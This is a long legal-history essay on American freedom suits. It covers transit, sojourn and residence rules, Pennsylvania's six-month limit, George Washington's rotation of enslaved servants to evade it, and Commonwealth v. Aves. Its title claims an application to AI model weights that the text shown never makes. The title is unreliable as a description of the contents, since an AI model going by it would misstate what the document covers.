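# Transit, Sojourn and Residence Rules in American Freedom Suits, and Their Application to AI Model Weights

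## Slaveholders who travelled, and the law they met in free states

A freedom suit was a court action in which a person held as a slave claimed to be legally free. Between the 1780s and 1860, some of the most contested American freedom suits concerned a journey. In these suits, a slaveholder from Virginia, Kentucky or South Carolina had taken an enslaved servant into a state that did not permit slavery, and the servant later argued that the visit had ended the slaveholder's legal power. The argument drew on the free soil rule, under which a person whom a slaveholder brought into a free jurisdiction could no longer be held as a slave. In some states the rule took effect on arrival, and in others only after a stay of several months. Courts in the slave states disagreed about whether freedom gained in the North lasted after the person returned home.

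According to the Center for the Study of Federalism, in *Fugitive Slaves and American Federalism* (2006), few masters took slaves north. But each case required the courts of one state to decide how far to honour the slave law of another, and by the 1850s governments were quarrelling over the question.

### How slavery ended in the North

Massachusetts courts ended slavery in the state all at once, at least in law. The state's constitution of 1780 declared that "all men are born free and equal." A year later Elizabeth Freeman, called Bett in the court papers, and a man known as Brom sued John Ashley, who held them both. Their lawyer argued that this clause had made slavery unlawful, and the jury agreed and freed them, as the Massachusetts Historical Society recounts in *The Legal End of Slavery in Massachusetts*. In 1783 Nathaniel Jennison was tried in *Commonwealth v. Jennison* for beating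 Quock Walker, whom he claimed to own. The state's chief justice, William Cushing, took the same view of the constitution. He told the jurors that slavery "is inconsistent with our own conduct and Constitution", and they convicted Jennison.

No judge wrote an opinion in the Walker case, as PBS notes, and some people at the time credited public opinion with abolition instead. Some masters also continued to hold people for years under the name of indentured service. Abolition had come without a statute, which mattered to visiting slaveholders. The legislature had set no period during which they could keep a slave in Massachusetts, so judges would have to decide whether there was one.

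Pennsylvania ended slavery gradually, through the General Assembly's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, passed on 1 March 1780. No child born in the state from then on would be a slave, but the child of an enslaved mother owed service to the mother's master until the age of twenty-eight. People already enslaved remained so for life if their owners registered them by 1 November. As a result, the number of slaves in the state fell from 3,737 in 1790 to 795 in 1810, 64 in 1840 and none by 1850, according to Keyser's chapter *The Pennsylvania Gradual Abolition Act* (2020).

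*The Lemmon Slave Case* (Gordan, 2006) describes a similar course in New York. In 1788 the legislature prohibited the sale of slaves brought into the state. In 1799 it promised eventual freedom to children born to enslaved mothers after 4 July of that year, and in 1817 it provided for the emancipation of those born earlier. Because some people remained lawfully enslaved in both states during this period, lawmakers could not simply declare that nobody there was a slave, and they needed express rules for visitors. Pennsylvania allowed travellers and sojourners to keep their domestic slaves for up to six months. New York allowed non-residents up to nine months until 1841, when it repealed the allowance.

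The Confederation Congress' *Ordinance of 1787*, usually called the Northwest Ordinance, set up a government for the territory north of the Ohio River that later became Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin. Its sixth article prohibited slavery and involuntary servitude there, except as punishment for crime, and allowed owners to reclaim people who escaped into the territory. A Kentucky slaveholder who crossed the river therefore entered territory where slavery was illegal, although some settlers there went on holding slaves for decades.

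### Transit, sojourn, residence and domicile

A law that makes an exception for visitors has to distinguish them from residents. The Pennsylvania act of 1780 exempted the domestic slaves of "persons passing through or sojourning in this state, and not becoming resident therein", a clause that distinguishes transit, sojourn and residence. Lawyers also used a fourth term, domicile, though people tend not to distinguish the four in ordinary speech.

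Transit means passing through a state and stopping no longer than the journey requires. A passenger who sleeps in a Philadelphia hotel because her connecting train leaves in the morning is in transit. In the dispute that reached the New York Court of Appeals as *Lemmon v. People*, Jonathan Lemmon pleaded on behalf of his wife Juliet that she was taking her slaves from Virginia to Texas and had landed at New York only for "passage and transit."

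A sojourn is a temporary stay for business or pleasure, such as a family's August at the seaside. It is longer than passing through but doesn't involve settling. Residence means living in a place for a time, whether or not one intends to stay for good. A student who rents a flat for the two years of a degree resides in the university town. Domicile is the place the law treats as a person's permanent home, and a person establishes it by living there with the intention to remain. If the student grew up in another town and has always meant to return there after the degree, that town is still her domicile.

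Judges of the period did not separate these words so neatly. The case that came closest to defining a sojourn, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sally Henry v. Henry W. Ball* (1816), arose under the law of a slave state. Maryland's 1796 act restricting the importation of slaves remained in force in the part of the District of Columbia that contained Washington. It freed any slave brought in "for sale, or to reside", but did not affect the rights of owners who were "travelling or sojourning" with slaves and later took those slaves away.

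Sally Henry was a child whom Henry Ball held as a slave in Virginia. He had placed her for a year with a Mrs. Rankin, who was to feed and clothe her in return for her work. In May 1810 Mrs. Rankin moved to Washington, where her husband was a marine officer, and took the girl along. Ball took her back to Virginia some months later, after seven or eight months in all with Mrs. Rankin. In her petition, Sally Henry argued that the move to Washington had freed her.

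Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed. He wrote that sojourning "means something more than 'travelling'" and covers a temporary rather than a permanent residence. He reasoned that the Maryland legislature had meant to stop slaveholders from settling slaves in the state permanently, and that working out the rest of a year's hire did not amount to settlement. He also held that the act penalised importation by an owner, whereas Mrs. Rankin had only hired the girl. Sally Henry therefore remained a slave. The ruling did not bind courts interpreting the law of Pennsylvania or Massachusetts, but judges in free states would also have to decide what kind of stay it had been and whose act had brought the person there. Lawyers came to use the term "voluntary introduction" for an entry by the slaveholder's own act or consent.

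*Ex parte Simmons* (1823), in the federal Circuit Court, E.D. Pennsylvania, shows how long a stay could be and still be treated as a sojourn. Simmons, who owned plantations in South Carolina, came to Philadelphia in February 1822 with his family and an enslaved domestic servant. He rented a house for one quarter, furnished it, and stayed for about ten and a half months. Justice Bushrod Washington applied the part of the Pennsylvania act that concerned sojourners, though most people would say that Simmons was living in Philadelphia, and found that he had overstayed its six-month limit.

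### What one state owed another

The federal Constitution gave slaveholders no right to travel through free states with slaves. The Center for the Study of Federalism explains that the Constitutional Convention did not directly protect such journeys and so left them to comity, one state's voluntary recognition of rights created by another state's law. For example, a state extends comity when it treats a couple as married because they wed lawfully in another state. In a dissent that Gelobter discusses in *Contrasting Legal Perspectives on the Necessity of Positive Law to Sustain Slavery* (2025), Justice John McLean described a country's recognition of foreign slavery as an act of comity that nobody could demand as a right.

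Slaveholders depended on comity, but so did a Black man who had become free by living in Illinois if he went back to Missouri and asked a court there to recognise his freedom under Illinois law. By the end of the period, most northern states refused passage to slaveholders with slaves, and southern states refused to recognise freedom acquired in the North.

Lawyers who argued against comity usually began with *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), an English case in the Court of King's Bench. Charles Stewart had come to England on business, intending to return, and had brought James Somerset with him as a slave. When Somerset left his service, Stewart had him put aboard a ship to be sold in Jamaica. Lord Mansfield held that slavery was so "odious" that only positive law, generally understood to mean an express enactment, could support it. English law did not authorise what Stewart had done, so Somerset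 had to go free.

Most historians now read *Somerset* narrowly, and the contemporary report supports them, because Mansfield decided only whether the ship's captain had given a lawful reason for detaining Somerset. Gordan reads the judgment more broadly, to mean that any slave brought to England became free, and American lawyers cited that version for most of a century. Several southern courts rejected its premise. In decisions that Gelobter summarises, the Louisiana Supreme Court in 1817 and the Missouri Supreme Court in 1845 held that slavery had grown up in America through trade and custom and had never needed a statute to make it lawful, so an appeal to *Somerset* that succeeded in Boston could fail in St. Louis.

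### People brought in and people who escaped

The Constitution's fugitive clause, not comity, governed the treatment of runaways. It applied to a person held to service in one state "escaping into another", and required the second state to deliver the fugitive up regardless of its own law. An act of Congress in 1793 allowed an owner to seize the fugitive, prove the claim before a judge or magistrate and receive a certificate that permitted removal. A second act, in 1850, put federal commissioners in charge. Pennsylvania's legislature had already declared in 1780 that its abolition act gave no shelter to runaways from other states.

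In 1823 Simmons asked Justice Washington for a certificate under the 1793 act to take his servant, who had remained in Philadelphia, back to South Carolina. Washington refused because both the act and the clause concerned people who fled across a state line, and Simmons had brought this man across it. The man's later refusal to leave made no difference, and an owner in Simmons's position had to "abide by the laws of this state". Washington relied on an earlier decision of the same court, *Butler v. Hopper*, and added that if the clause covered people whose owners carried them into a state, Pennsylvania's limit on visitors' slaves would be void.

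The distinction could also work against the person claiming freedom. Emanuel Gasbury's owner let him go from Virginia to Washington to see his wife, on condition that he return by a certain day. He stayed some months past it. An agent of the owner caught him, but he got away, and the agent sold him while he was still at large. In *Emanuel Gasbury v. Henry W. Ball*, the D.C. Circuit Court treated him as an escaped slave whose presence and sale in the city gave him no claim to freedom, although he had first arrived there with permission.

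Runaways were far more numerous than enslaved travellers. Estimates put the number who reached the North between 1850 and 1861 above 10,000. The free soil rule did not help them, because federal law overrode it in their case. The law of transit, sojourn and residence developed around people whom slaveholders had brought into free states, because a state could choose its own rule only for them.

### Getting a case before a judge

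One route into court was habeas corpus, an order requiring whoever holds a person to produce them and give written reasons, called a return, for the detention. The judge discharges the prisoner if the reasons are not legally sufficient. An outsider could apply on the captive's behalf, which mattered when the captive was locked in a ship's hold or a boarding house. Somerset's three godparents obtained the writ for him, according to Lincoln's Inn, the London lawyers' society to which Mansfield belonged. In the Lemmon case the applicant was Louis Napoleon, a Black New Yorker and an officer of an antislavery society. He applied on 6 November 1852, the day after the Lemmons' steamship docked, and the judge freed all eight people a week later. The Northwest Ordinance guaranteed the writ to the territory's inhabitants.

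The other route was the freedom suit proper, in which the enslaved person was the plaintiff. Adults sued in their own names, but a child needed a "next friend", an adult who conducted the case on the child's behalf. William Henry was next friend to his daughter Sally, and Francis Scott Key argued her case in the Supreme Court. The form of action varied. Maryland law had a petition for freedom, while Brom and Bett began with a writ of replevin, which was used to recover property wrongly taken. Quock Walker's status was settled in his suit against Jennison for assault.

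Habeas corpus suited an enslaved person who was still on free soil, when speed mattered. People tended to bring freedom suits later, often in a slave state after the slaveholder had returned there, and these suits could last for years. Dred Scott first sued in 1846 and finally lost in 1857. Plaintiffs in southern courts also started at a disadvantage. Virginia's judges presumed that a person of African descent was a slave unless that person proved otherwise, but presumed white and Native American claimants free. In Missouri, Gelobter reports, the statute that allowed freedom suits put the burden of proof on the person claiming freedom.

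### Main laws and cases by date

- 1772: *Somerset v. Stewart* (England)
- 1780: Pennsylvania's gradual abolition act, amended in 1788
- 1783: *Commonwealth v. Jennison* (Massachusetts)
- 1787: Northwest Ordinance
- 1793: first federal Fugitive Slave Act
- 1796: Maryland's act on the importation of slaves
- 1799: New York's gradual abolition act
- 1816: *Henry v. Ball* (U.S. Supreme Court)
- 1817: New York's second emancipation act, with the nine-month allowance for visitors
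- 1820: *Rankin v. Lydia* (Kentucky)
- 1823: *Ex parte Simmons* (federal circuit court, Pennsylvania)
- 1824: *Lunsford v. Coquillon* (Louisiana)
- 1836: *Commonwealth v. Aves* (Massachusetts)
- 1841: New York's repeal of the nine-month allowance
- 1850: second federal Fugitive Slave Act
- 1851: *Strader v. Graham* (U.S. Supreme Court)
- 1852: *Scott v. Emerson* (Missouri)
- 1857: *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (U.S. Supreme Court)
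- 1860: *Lemmon v. People* (New York)

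## Pennsylvania's six-month limit and the practice of rotation

Pennsylvania's legislature had fixed the length of a lawful visit, so lawyers there argued about the statute's wording. Most of these arguments concerned section 10 of the 1780 act, a single long sentence that set a general rule, made exceptions for certain owners and attached conditions to those exceptions.

### Section 10 of the 1780 act

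Under the general rule, nobody could hold a person "of any nation or color" in Pennsylvania as a slave or servant for life unless the owner had entered that person's name in the register of 1780. Visitors' slaves were not in the register, so without an exception, a Maryland family driving to New York would have lost its legal claim to an enslaved coachman on entering Pennsylvania.

The Pennsylvania General Assembly therefore exempted domestic slaves who attended foreign ministers, consuls or delegates to Congress from other states. It also exempted domestic slaves who attended people passing through or sojourning in the state without becoming resident, and enslaved seamen who worked on ships that did not belong to Pennsylvanians. "Domestic" covered a cook, a valet or a lady's maid but not, on its ordinary meaning, labourers whom an owner brought in to dig a canal.

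A traveller or sojourner lost the exemption by becoming a resident, by selling the slave to an inhabitant of Pennsylvania, or by keeping the slave in the state "longer than six months". Members of Congress, foreign ministers and consuls could not sell to inhabitants either, but the six-month limit did not apply to them. The conditions on sale and time referred to "such domestic slaves", so, read literally, neither applied to seamen.

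Some copies of the act, including the one on the history website ExplorePAHistory, lack the words exempting congressmen and diplomats from the time limit. The omission may explain why accounts of the law disagree about this exemption. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court quoted the missing words in 1814, in a case that depended on them.

Under Section 10, an enslaved person who stayed past the limit became free automatically, because the general rule then took effect. She did not have to register or apply to an official. In practice, an owner who disagreed could keep treating her as a slave until a court stopped him. Another section of the act barred slaves from testifying against free people, which probably made it harder for her to prove when she had arrived.

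The legislators expected some evasion. An owner might, for example, call a slave an indentured servant and produce a contract for forty years' labour. The legislature therefore limited such contracts to seven years for Black adults. Black servants who were under twenty-one when their service began could be held until they turned twenty-eight.

### What the 1788 amendment changed

Eight years later, Pennsylvania's legislators complained that "ill disposed persons" had been exploiting defects in the law. In response, the General Assembly passed *An Act to Explain and Amend an Act* on 29 March 1788.

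The amendment dealt first with owners who were not really visitors. Under section 10 alone, a slaveholder who moved to Philadelphia for good might have called himself a sojourner for his first six months. From 1788, any slave whom a resident brought into the state became free immediately, and so did any slave whose owner came "with an intention to settle and reside". An owner who intended to return home could still keep a slave in the state for up to six months.

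The longest section concerned people whom owners took out of Pennsylvania. It prohibited removal, without the enslaved person's consent, for any of these purposes:

- to change the person's place of abode;
- to keep a pregnant woman out of the state until she had given birth;
- to bring the person back into the state "after the expiration of six months" from the first arrival there.

The rule on pregnancy protected the child. A child born in Pennsylvania would be free at twenty-eight, while one born in Maryland would be a slave for life. An owner could therefore gain a great deal by sending a pregnant woman to Maryland for the last few weeks before the birth.

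For consent to be valid, two justices of the peace had to examine the person in private, and if the person was under twenty-one, any parents had to agree as well. The justices then recorded the reason for the removal and the destination, and gave the person a copy of the record.

An owner who broke these rules owed £75 for each offence, and so did anyone who helped. Anyone could sue for the money and keep half, and the other half went to the poor of the place from which the owner had taken the person. The same act fined people £50 for moving husbands and wives, or parents and small children, more than ten miles apart without consent. Anyone who carried a Black person off by force or fraud into slavery elsewhere faced a £100 fine and six to twelve months of hard labour.

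### Residents, sojourners and members of Congress

In *Butler v. Hopper* (Circuit Court, D. Pennsylvania, 1806), Pierce Butler of South Carolina claimed exemption both as a member of Congress and as a sojourner, and failed on both grounds. Since 1794 he had kept a house in Philadelphia, where he lived with his children and servants, among them an enslaved man named Ben. Each October he took Ben south to his plantations and stayed until the following May or June. In September 1805 Ben obtained a writ of habeas corpus, and a Pennsylvania court released him. Butler then went to federal court.

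The jury returned a special verdict, which stated the facts and left the judge to apply the law. It found that Butler had served in Congress from 1794 until January 1805, except for two years when he sat in South Carolina's legislature. It also found that he had "resided" in Philadelphia throughout, apart from his visits to the South.

Justice Bushrod Washington held that Butler had lost the congressional exemption during the two-year gap. Butler could have kept Ben in those years only as a sojourner, and the jury had found that he was a resident. Washington admitted that the plantations, the long absences and the seat in another state's legislature were strong evidence against a change of home. But he reasoned that a man could settle in one state while keeping an estate in another, and that the jury might have heard evidence that Butler had done so. Like other judges of the period, Washington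 used "resident" and "domiciled" interchangeably.

Butler's side also had a constitutional objection, though it did not press it. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and arguably Pennsylvania could not restrict their entry either. Washington replied that the clause applied to Congress, not the states, and that most slave states had import laws of their own, although less strict ones.

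Ben had been in the South from October to May or June every year, so he had probably never spent six full months in a row in Philadelphia. If his freedom had depended on the six-month limit, and the months had to be consecutive, he might well have remained a slave. He won because his owner was a resident, and the law gave residents no grace period.

A sitting congressman was in a stronger position, as the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's decision in *Commonwealth ex rel. Lewis v. Holloway* (1814) shows. Langdon Cheves, who represented South Carolina in the House of Representatives, rented a house in Germantown, near Philadelphia, and lived there with his family while Congress was in recess. Lewis, an enslaved domestic servant, worked there for more than six months between March and December 1813. He then left, and a magistrate jailed him as a runaway.

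Lewis's lawyers pointed out that the legislature had written the exemption in 1780 for a different body, the Congress that existed before the federal Constitution. They also argued that it covered a member only while Congress was sitting and during a reasonable time for travel, because its purpose was to let him bring servants when he came on public business.

Chief Justice William Tilghman rejected these arguments. He reasoned that both Congresses had to gather members from distant states in one place, and that southern members of either would bring their servants. Congress had sat in Philadelphia for ten years under the new Constitution, and nobody had interfered with those servants. The legislature had also treated the exemption as still in force when it amended the law in 1788, after Pennsylvania had ratified the Constitution.

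Tilghman also reasoned that the war with Britain had closed the sea route to Charleston, that Congress had met once during the period, and that the president might have recalled it at any moment. He wrote that the southern states would never have joined the Union if the others had not yielded to them on slavery. Lewis went back to jail as Cheves's slave. Butler had lost Ben because he spent two years out of Congress, but Cheves kept Lewis even though the seat of government was no longer in Pennsylvania.

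Simmons, the South Carolina planter who outstayed the limit by more than four months, held no such office. Evidence showed that his servant had worked for him in Philadelphia for all or the greatest part of his stay. The Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did not need exact dates, because even the greatest part was far more than six months. Justice Washington also did not have to decide whether a man who rents and furnishes a house has become a resident, since the time limit alone made the servant free.

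### George Washington's household in Philadelphia

The best-documented attempt to avoid the limit took place in the president's house. When the federal government moved to Philadelphia in 1790, George Washington brought eight enslaved people with him, according to Lawler's *Washington, the Enslaved, and the 1780 Law*. The act of 1780 exempted members of Congress but did not mention a president, because the country did not yet have one. The Pennsylvania legislature defeated a bill that would have exempted the officers of all three branches of the federal government.

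Washington was touring the southern states in the spring of 1791 as the six months were running out. On 5 April the attorney general, Edmund Randolph, called on Martha Washington to warn her that three people he held as slaves had told him they would claim their freedom the next day. He thought the enslaved adults in the president's household might do the same.

Tobias Lear, Washington's secretary, reported the visit in a letter included in Northern Virginia Community College's collection *George Washington’s Dilemma over Pennsylvania’s Act for Gradual Abolition of Slavery*. Randolph lost the people he held because he had become a citizen of Pennsylvania to practise in its courts, and under the 1788 amendment residents could not keep slaves they had brought into the state.

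The president replied from Richmond on 12 April. In the *Letter from George Washington to Tobias Lear*, he suggested that his case was different because he lived in Philadelphia only as an officer of government. But he was not sure this would protect him. All but two of the people concerned were "dower" slaves, who belonged to the estate of Martha Washington's first husband, and if they became free, he might have to pay the estate for them.

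Washington told Lear to take advice and, if there was a danger, to send them home to Virginia "under pretext that may deceive both them and the Public". Martha Washington could travel to Mount Vernon, his Virginia estate, and her maid and a servant named Austin would naturally go with her. Lear could send Hercules, the cook, by stagecoach, as though only to cook during the family's stay. Only Lear and Mrs. Washington were to know the real reason.

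Lear consulted Randolph without revealing that he had heard from the president, and reported the answer on 24 April. Randolph told him that anyone who remained in Pennsylvania for six months could claim freedom, whatever had brought that person there. He said this applied even to the slaves of congressmen, which, as Lawler notes, contradicts the act. Washington had assumed that the younger servants could not make a claim, but Randolph said that after six months they could apply to the overseers of the poor, local officials who would bind them to a master for a period of service. After that, nobody could take them out of the state without their consent.

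The abolition society in Philadelphia had decided not to help people enslaved by federal officers or members of Congress. Its chief lawyer, William Lewis, was the federal attorney for Pennsylvania. The editorial notes in *The Papers of George Washington* suggest that the society's leaders wanted to avoid a clash with the government. Randolph warned that others in the city would be less cautious.

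He also described a way round the law. If the slaves left Pennsylvania before the six months were up, even for a single day, "a new era would commence on their return". Moving people out before a time limit expires and then bringing them back is called rotation. New Jersey, where slavery was still legal, was about a mile from Philadelphia by boat.

Lear already had a plan for most of the household, and the letters and the notes to them show where people went.

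| Person | Movement in 1791 |
|---|---|
| Giles and Paris | Left with the president on 21 March, after less than four months, and never returned to Philadelphia |
| Austin | Left for Mount Vernon on 19 or 20 April to visit his wife; due back around the end of the month |
| Richmond | Due to sail for Alexandria, Virginia, on 25 April |
| Ona Judge (called Oney) and Christopher Sheels | Went to Trenton, New Jersey, with Martha Washington from 17 to 19 May |
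| Hercules | Due to leave for Virginia on 6 June, after the six months had passed |
| Moll | Stayed beyond the six months |

Lear wrote that if Hercules declined to go home early, it would be strong proof that he meant to claim his freedom. Someone then told Hercules why he was being asked to leave, and he said he was mortified that anyone could doubt his loyalty. Lear believed him. To show that she trusted him, Martha Washington let him stay until the six months were over.

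Lawler argues that Hercules nevertheless remained a slave because he did not register with the overseers of the poor, which Lawler calls a vital second step. Section 10 does not require adults to register, and in 1823 Justice Washington found Simmons's servant free without mentioning registration. Unless the president had some exemption, Hercules and Moll were probably free under Pennsylvania law by the time they left the state. Neither is known to have claimed freedom, and doing so would have been far harder once they were back in Virginia.

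Lear was uneasy about his part in this. He told Washington that he would never have helped "prolong the slavery of a human being" if he had not been confident that these people would eventually be freed. The editors take this as a sign that Washington had already confided to Lear that he intended to free them.

The household made fourteen trips to Mount Vernon between March 1791 and October 1796, and Lawler writes that the Washingtons used them to rotate people out of Pennsylvania. Ona Judge escaped from the house in Philadelphia in May 1796 and reached Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Hercules escaped from Mount Vernon in February 1797. Judge had lived in Philadelphia, on and off, for more than five years. But if Randolph was right that a single day outside the state restarted the six months, she had never completed six continuous months there, so she was still legally a slave when she fled, and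 her owners could pursue her under the federal fugitive act.

### How the courts counted six months

In *The Commonwealth v. Chambre* (1794), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania first had to decide what counted as a month. A widow had fled to Philadelphia from the French colony of St. Domingo, now Haiti, after fire destroyed the town of Cape François. She brought two enslaved women, Magdalen and Zare. After five calendar months and three weeks, she moved with them to Burlington, New Jersey, reportedly to avoid the act. The women ran away, returned to Philadelphia and claimed their freedom.

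Their lawyers argued that "months" in a statute meant lunar months of twenty-eight days. Six lunar months make 168 days, and the women had been in the city slightly longer. The lawyers added that even if people usually counted by the calendar, a court should prefer the meaning that favoured liberty and prevented evasion of the act.

The judges ruled without hearing Mrs. Chambre's counsel. They held unanimously that the legislature had meant calendar months, as it had in other acts, and that there was nothing "illegal, or improper" in what she had done. Magdalen and Zare went back to her. An owner could therefore leave Pennsylvania a week before the limit, apparently to keep her slaves, and the court would not object. But Mrs. Chambre had not planned to bring the women back, so the judges had no reason to consider an owner who left for a day and returned.

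In 1821 the same court did rule on interrupted stays, in the case of Charity, a woman whom Norman Bruce had held as a slave. According to the opinion, which the legal database Counsel Stack publishes, the six months had to be a single period that "cannot be made up of different points of time joined together". The judge compared this rule to other laws that required continuity, such as the requirement that a person claiming land by long possession hold it for twenty-one years without interruption.

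The court also considered how Charity came to be in Pennsylvania. The jury had to consider whether Bruce had known of her entry or authorised the men who might have brought her. Her side complained that this required her to prove his consent, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Sally Henry's claim in Washington failed on the same point, because the person who brought her into the city had hired her but did not own her.

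An example shows how much depended on the method of counting. Suppose a Virginia merchant comes to Philadelphia on business on 1 March 1801 with an enslaved valet and plans to go home the following winter. On 10 August he sends the valet to Trenton. The valet returns on 12 August and stays until 20 January 1802, when both men leave for Virginia.

On the continuous count, the valet's first stay, from March to August, lasts only five months and nine days. A new six-month period begins on 12 August and would end on 12 February 1802. He leaves twenty-three days before that date, so he is still a slave, although he has spent more than ten and a half months in Pennsylvania.

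On a cumulative count, the visit to Trenton only pauses the six-month period for two days. The valet had twenty-two days left when he went, and he completes them on 3 September 1801. He has been free for over four months by the time the merchant takes him south. The same method would have delayed Ona Judge's and Christopher Sheels's freedom in 1791 by about two days, whereas Randolph's method delayed it by almost six months.

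Legislators could write a cumulative rule if they wanted one. The Alexandria law at issue in *Simmons v. Gird* (U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Columbia, 1814) counted a full year in one stay, and also separate stays "at different times" that added up to a year. The enslaved man in that case had arrived in Alexandria, gone to sea and come back, and he had reached the total only if his time on the voyage counted. Pennsylvania's legislators had used no such words, which supports the court's decision in Charity's case. On the other side, Magdalen and Zare's lawyers had argued that judges should read a law against slavery in favour of liberty. Read that way, "retained in this state longer than six months" could easily describe the merchant's valet.

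### Whether rotation broke the 1788 amendment

Popular accounts often claim that the 1788 amendment had already prohibited rotation, and that Washington was therefore breaking Pennsylvania law in 1791. The amendment listed purposes for which owners could not take people out of the state, and the claim rests on the last of these, which was to bring them back more than six months after they first arrived.

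On a broad reading, this describes rotation, in which an owner takes a person out of the state in order to bring them back and keep holding them. The six months run from the day the person was "first brought into this state", and the word "first" suggests that the legislators expected repeated entries. They also did not provide for subtracting time spent out of the state. Washington did not have the consent that the law required, since Lear's letters mention no examination before two justices and Washington had ordered Lear to deceive the people concerned. He was also not a congressman, minister or consul, the only owners this section exempted.

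Even this broad reading does not cover the most famous trip, to Trenton. It applies only to plans to return someone after the six months had passed, and the six months from first arrival ended around the end of May 1791. Ona Judge and Christopher Sheels came back from Trenton on 19 May, and Austin was due back even earlier. The broad reading does cover Hercules, whom the Washingtons sent away in June and intended to bring back, and most of the later journeys to Mount Vernon.

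On a narrow reading, the section did not protect a visitor's slave during the first six months. The £75 penalty applied to removals by which a person "would lose those benefits and privileges" that Pennsylvania law secured. A registered slave's unborn child had such a benefit, and so did a servant who would be free at twenty-eight. A visitor's enslaved cook in her fifth month in the state arguably had no such benefit to lose yet. The section is also badly worded, and "after the expiration of six months" could refer to the removal instead of the return. On that reading, the section only stopped owners from taking away people who had already passed the limit.

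The Chambre decision gives the narrow reading some support. Mrs. Chambre had moved two women to New Jersey to live, and nothing suggests that they had consented before two justices. If the section had applied to visitors' slaves from the day they arrived, she would have broken its rule against changing a person's place of abode, yet the judges saw nothing illegal in her conduct. This support is limited because the report of the case mentions only the act of 1780, and perhaps nobody raised the amendment. Randolph's advice also supports the narrow reading, but he had just lost three people because he misjudged Pennsylvania law.

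Mount Vernon, the organisation that now runs Washington's estate, says in its account of the act that the amendment's rule on intending residents did not affect the Washingtons, who lived in Pennsylvania only temporarily. That is correct, but the rule on removal was separate and could still have applied to them.

The broad reading makes better sense of the words about return, and the later rotations probably did break the amendment. But a breach would not have freed anyone. The 1788 amendment freed the slaves of intending residents and children whose owners failed to register them, but it set only a £75 penalty for unlawful removal. Someone in Philadelphia could have sued the president for that money, but to become free under the six-month limit, Ona Judge would still have needed a court to add her separate stays together.

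### The repeal of 1847

Pennsylvania ended the visitors' exemption in 1847, in a statute that was mainly about kidnapping and runaways. The Carlisle Herald & Expositor printed it in full on 16 June 1847 under the heading *An Act*. Section 7 repealed the part of the 1780 act that allowed owners to bring slaves into the state and keep them there for six months "or for any period of time whatsoever". Those last words seem broad enough to have also ended the special position of congressmen and diplomats. The same section removed the rule that barred slaves from testifying against free people.

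The legislators left the general rule of 1780 in place. With no exception for visitors, a slave whose owner brought her into Pennsylvania was now free on arrival. Rotating slaves out of the state no longer served any purpose, because there was no six-month period left to interrupt. New York had repealed its own nine-month allowance six years earlier.

Runaways gained much less, since federal law still governed their return. The legislature could only withdraw the state's help. It prohibited Pennsylvania's judges, aldermen and justices of the peace from hearing claims under the federal act of 1793, and set a fine of $500 to $1,000 for any alderman or justice of the peace who heard one. It also barred owners from using the state's jails to hold most people they claimed as fugitives.

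Even passing through Philadelphia was now a risk for slaveholders. In 1855, an abolitionist boarded a boat carrying Jane Johnson and her owner and told Johnson that she was free.

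## Temporary visits in Massachusetts: Commonwealth v. Aves

Pennsylvania's legislature had set a time limit for visiting slaveholders, but no Massachusetts statute gave visitors a grace period. A family from New Orleans could therefore spend the summer in Boston without knowing whether the law would let them take an enslaved servant home. The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, decided the question in August 1836, in the case of a girl of about six named Med.

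### How Med came before the court

Mary Slater of New Orleans came to Boston in 1836 to visit her father, Thomas Aves. She brought Med, a girl whom she and her husband held as a slave under Louisiana law. According to Melton's encyclopedia entry *Commonwealth v. Aves: 1836*, Mrs. Slater fell ill during the visit and asked her father to look after the girl until she recovered. She meant to take Med back to New Orleans afterwards.

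The Boston Female Anti-Slavery Society heard that the child was in the city and hired lawyers. Levin Harris formally applied for a writ of habeas corpus. The Liberator Files, a website about the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, identifies him as a Boston mariner. Under the state's newly revised statutes, the sheriff brought the child to court and summoned Aves to explain under oath why he held her. Aves answered that he was acting for his daughter. Mr. Slater then supported the claim through an attorney, so the judges treated it as his.

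*American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) recounts that few Boston lawyers wanted to represent Aves. Benjamin Robbins Curtis, a young lawyer who feared that antislavery agitation was endangering the Union, eventually agreed. Twenty-one years later he wrote the main dissent in *Dred Scott*. Ellis Gray Loring, a prominent abolitionist, argued the other side with Rufus Choate and Samuel Sewall. The judges heard arguments from nine in the morning until seven at night, with hardly a break, and ruled unanimously a week later.

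### The question and the argument

In *Commonwealth v. Aves*, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw defined the question narrowly. A citizen of a slave state comes to Massachusetts "for any temporary purpose of business or pleasure", stays for some time without acquiring a domicile, and brings a slave as a personal attendant. May the visitor restrain the slave during the stay, and take the slave away at the end against the slave's will?

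Med's stay in Boston was a sojourn. The Slaters asked only to keep her in their custody and take her home. They did not claim that they could sell her there or exercise an owner's other powers. Shaw had assumed that earlier Massachusetts decisions covered the point, and was surprised to find none in the published reports.

His argument had four premises:

1. Slavery exists only by force of local law, and that law has no effect outside the state that made it.
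2. Massachusetts law gives nobody authority to detain a person as a slave, or to remove a person from the state as one.
3. Comity cannot supply the authority, because it would let owners hold slaves in Massachusetts for any length of time short of domicile.
4. The fugitive clause of the federal Constitution cannot supply it either, because the clause covers only people who escape.

Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw concluded that an owner who voluntarily brought a slave into Massachusetts could not detain that person there or take them away by force.

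### Slavery as a product of local law

Shaw started from *Somerset* but did not treat slavery as void everywhere. Although he thought it contrary to natural right, British and American judges had held that it did not violate the law of nations, the rules that independent states accept in dealing with one another. In *Madrazo v. Willes*, for example, an English court awarded damages to a Spaniard after a British subject seized his ship with three hundred slaves on board. Massachusetts courts therefore had to respect what Louisiana permitted within its borders. If someone signed a promissory note in New Orleans for the price of a slave and was later sued on it in Boston, the court would enforce it.

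The owner's right had no legal basis outside Louisiana. Shaw cited *Forbes v. Cochrane*, an English case about slaves who fled a plantation in East Florida and reached a British warship. Their owner sued the ship's commander for harbouring them and lost, because his right came from Florida's law and applied only where that law was in force. Shaw could also accept the southern judges' objection that American slavery rested on custom, because he counted custom as a kind of positive law, and a Louisiana custom, like a Louisiana statute, applied only within the state.

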